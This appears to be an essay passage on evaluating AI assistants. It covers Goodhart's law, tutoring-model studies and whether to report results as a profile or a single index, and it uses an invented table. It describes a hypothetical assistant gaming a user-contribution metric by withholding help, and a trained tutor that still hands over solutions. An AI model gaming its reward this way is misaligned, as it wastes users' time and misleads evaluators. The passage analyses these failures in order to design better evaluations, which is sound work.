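A developer that expects evaluators to measure co-created value may train its assistant to score well on that measure. Suppose B's developer rewards it for the share of information in the application that comes from the user. B could stop doing calculations and make the owner type every sentence herself. Her measured contribution might rise from 40% to 90%, while the application's mark stays at 82 and the work takes six evenings instead of three.

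Researchers have seen a version of this trade-off in tutoring. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes training a tutor with a penalty for giving away solutions. A higher penalty improved the tutor's teaching score but reduced students' success at solving problems. Students succeeded most often with no penalty, because the tutor gave them the answers.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to avoid the conflict by rewarding learning itself. Their student was a small language model. They estimated how often it could solve a new variant of a problem before the lesson, and again afterwards with the tutor's words hidden, so it could draw only on what it had written itself. If the success rate improved, the gain was:

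gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A student who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Handing over the solution no longer raised the reward, but a tutor trained on this gain alone still did it in 61% of conversations. It achieved the same gain as a tutor that didn't, so the reward did not discourage handovers. Macina and colleagues had to replace the reward with a penalty for any lesson in which the tutor handed over the solution.

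The trained tutor more than doubled how often it pressed students to justify their answers, although the reward did not explicitly include this. But it no longer gradually withdrew support, for example by setting independent work. Withdrawing support helps only over several problems, and each training conversation covered just one. An assistant trained on the quality of single loan applications could similarly lose behaviour that would help the owner with her second application.

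Both results are examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim for it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is safe, because the true goal can't be specified exactly. Automated measures are most at risk of this because developers can run them millions of times. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), for instance, uses language models both to write users' requests and to score how well the replies support human agency. It is meant as a diagnostic tool and calls for randomised trials of the behaviour it measures, but a developer could already train on its scores.

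The six-week test is harder to exploit because a developer can't wait six weeks after every training step. The developer will use a faster substitute, such as a score computed from transcripts. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers need to know whether such a score measures what they think it does before anyone optimises it. They should check again after training, since the score may no longer measure the same thing. The final trial should also use owners, fictional firms and markers that the developer had no access to.

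Researchers can spot withheld help more easily if they report time and quality alongside user contribution. It also helps to have each owner list, before the study, the decisions she wants to make herself. If she listed how much to borrow and whether to hire, the assistant deserves credit for leaving those decisions to her, but not for making her add up twelve months of takings, unless she said she wanted to learn how.

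### A profile or a single index?

The researcher could publish the results as a profile, with a separate line for each quantity, or combine them into one number. The profile might look like this, again with invented results.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's mark working alone | 91 | 74 | – |
| Mark in the four weeks | 90 | 82 | 50 |
| Human augmentation | +40 | +32 | – |
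| Synergy | −1 | +8 | – |
| Unaided mark after six weeks | 44 | 58 | 50 |
| Owners who caught the false figure | 35% | 60% | – |
| Evenings spent on her own application | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Goal attainment (50 is as expected) | 51 | 52 | 48 |

An owner in a hurry can see that A would save her an evening, and a trainee bookkeeper can see that B would teach her more. The profile should also show margins of error. With 125 owners per group, the 1-point difference in goal attainment is well within chance, so it doesn't show which assistant better helps people reach their goals, or that the two are equal. To claim that they are equal, the researcher would have to set beforehand the largest difference she would ignore, and the whole confidence interval for the difference would have to fall within that limit.

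The argument for an index is that somebody usually has to choose a single assistant. A developer can release only one version as the default, and a bank that recommends an assistant to its customers has to name one. If the results are reported in eight rows, a company will advertise the rows it wins, and a busy reader may look only at the first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to register either one main outcome or a composite with justified weights, because they then have to decide on trade-offs before they know which product the weights will favour. Registering one main outcome also makes it harder to search through many results for one that is favourable by chance.

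These are good arguments for committing to weights in advance, but weaker ones for publishing only the total. The formula for A and B is itself an index, with p as the weight. At p = 0.3, A wins by 1.4 points, and at p = 0.4, B wins by 0.8. Nobody could defend one of these weights over the other for all owners, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that such a small change in the weight would reverse the ranking.

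Existing indices have the same weakness. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues show ImpactBench's results as a wheel for each model because a single score would hide, for example, that a model supports physical health but undermines learning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the AI models that academic papers evaluate, repeated its analyses with different measures of model capability. One of its findings held with Arena's scores but not with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Developers can also train a model to score well on an index more easily, because they can raise the total through whichever part is easiest to improve and let the others fall.

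The researcher should therefore publish the profile and the value of p at which the better choice changes from A to B. An owner can compare that value with how often she expects to work alone. A bank or developer that has to choose for everyone can still use an index, but it should state its estimate of p and how wrong that estimate would have to be to change the decision.
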